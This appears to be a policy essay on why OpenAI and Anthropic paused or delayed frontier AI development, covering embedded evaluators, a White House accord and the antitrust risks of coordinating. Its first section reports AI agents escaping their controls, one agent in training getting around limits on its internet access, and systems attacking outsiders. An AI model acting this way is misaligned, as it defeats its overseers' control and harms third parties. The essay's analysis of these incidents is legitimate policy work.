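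### Other reasons to slow down

OpenAI had obvious reasons to pause after its agents escaped their controls. The Press Trust of India reported that the September pause followed another such incident, in which an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. A company whose systems attack outsiders could face lawsuits and lose customers, so it might pause even if it had no concern about a shared disaster. The plans of OpenAI's rivals may therefore have had little effect on its decision.

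OpenAI still presents its pause as a sacrifice. Altman and Brockman write that it came "at a real competitive cost" and that they decided on it without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Their own statement is the only evidence that the pause set OpenAI back, but if it is accurate, OpenAI was willing to let its closest rivals gain ground, at least for a few weeks.

Incidents explain Anthropic's delay less well. Amodei said no particular incident had caused it, though in his September essay he gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was that AI development had been speeding up since the summer.

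Anthropic's stock market listing is another possible explanation. The company began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches argues that he presented the same fact first to investors, as a risk that "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and later to the public, as leadership on safety. The listing document makes it more likely that Anthropic did delay something, because false statements in it could have legal consequences. It also shows that the company had made the decision before it sold its shares.

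Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay or expected it to do no harm. An index provider was adding the company at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy. Investors may also have been reacting to other news in Amodei's essay, which described how Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell.

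A company that expects regulation may also lose little by complying early. In a May 2026 post, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fitted California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Moving first may also help a company shape the rules. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is trying. The law would therefore restrict Anthropic too, but it would also stop rivals from gaining ground while Anthropic waited. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would support common limits for the same reason.

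Critics suspect a more self-interested motive. Freedom Bunker reports the view of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that the leading developers would write rules only they could afford to follow. Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The cost would fall hardest on a company just catching up, so the proposals could protect the leaders' position even if the leaders did not intend this.

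These explanations are compatible. A company can learn from an incident that the danger is greater than it thought, while the prospect of a listing or a new law reduces what it would lose by slowing down. The case for a race model would be stronger if a company slowed down only after learning that its rival had slowed down, or sped up after learning that its rival hadn't. The public announcements so far don't give enough detail about timing to show whether either happened.

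### Letting outsiders check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew when pretraining was originally due to start or will see it begin. Embedded evaluators could help solve this problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.

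A short monitoring lag helps two firms keep a cautious pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but evaluators shorten that lag only if their findings reach the rival. If an evaluator discovers a secret training run but has to keep it confidential, the rival gets no reason to trust the developer. Evaluators also need to know about a developer's plans, not just its models, since the developer could otherwise start its next training run early without breaking any visible rule.

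Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's study shows what outsiders can learn from internal data, and its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was awkward for a company asking others to slow down. But thezvi reports that developers want to protect their intellectual property and so have not given evaluators the full access an employee has. Those secrets become more valuable the closer two rivals are, so evaluators may find access hardest to get where the theory suggests they would be most useful.

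### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to press reports from the time. The accord is voluntary and the government can't enforce it. Alberto reports that Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier that month, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

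Unlike a deal between only OpenAI and Anthropic, the accord includes Google. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. But it sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model such rules have little effect unless developers are already using all their computing power.

It could still make a later agreement on speed easier to verify, if the auditors could see how much computing power each company used for training. This would also depend on what happened after a bad audit. The major developers already test their models and use outside testers, as thezvi notes, but those tests can't stop a release. Under Amodei's proposed law, a public authority could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

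### When pacing becomes collusion

US antitrust law generally lets a company slow down on its own, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may be illegal. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have announced separate pauses instead of a joint one. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's policy paper proposes combining joint action by the leading developers with government measures to help them monitor one another.

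Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in their October article for the *Washington Monthly*, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They also propose a way to organise safety talks until the government takes the lead.

The economic models show why their suspicion is reasonable. In Lee and Wilde's patent race, two firms earn more if they agree to go slower, although their research endangers nobody and customers wait longer for the invention. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms that slow down can also earn more, but the gain comes from avoiding a disaster. A regulator that knew only that both firms had agreed to slow down and expected higher profits couldn't tell which situation it faced.

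What the companies slow down is a better clue to whether they are acting as a cartel. A cartel would raise prices or keep finished products off the market. Developers that only wanted more time for safety could delay training more dangerous systems and still compete as hard as before to sell their existing ones. Anthropic's continued releases and OpenAI's discounts are therefore evidence against a cartel, though critics take the releases as a sign that Anthropic's delay wasn't serious.

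A common government rule would avoid much of the problem, because each developer would obey the law without needing an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both want common standards, but companies that help write them could set thresholds that suit their own methods or keep others out. An exemption limited to specific safety measures, with a public body watching the talks, would carry less risk than permission to agree on the overall pace of development.

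Monitoring also creates a risk of collusion. To trust each other, two developers need to know what the other is training and when, but the same information would help them fix prices or divide the market if they wanted to. Embedded evaluators could tell each developer and the government whether the other developer had kept to an agreed limit, without revealing its plans. The developers could then slow down together while sharing less of the information they would need to collude.
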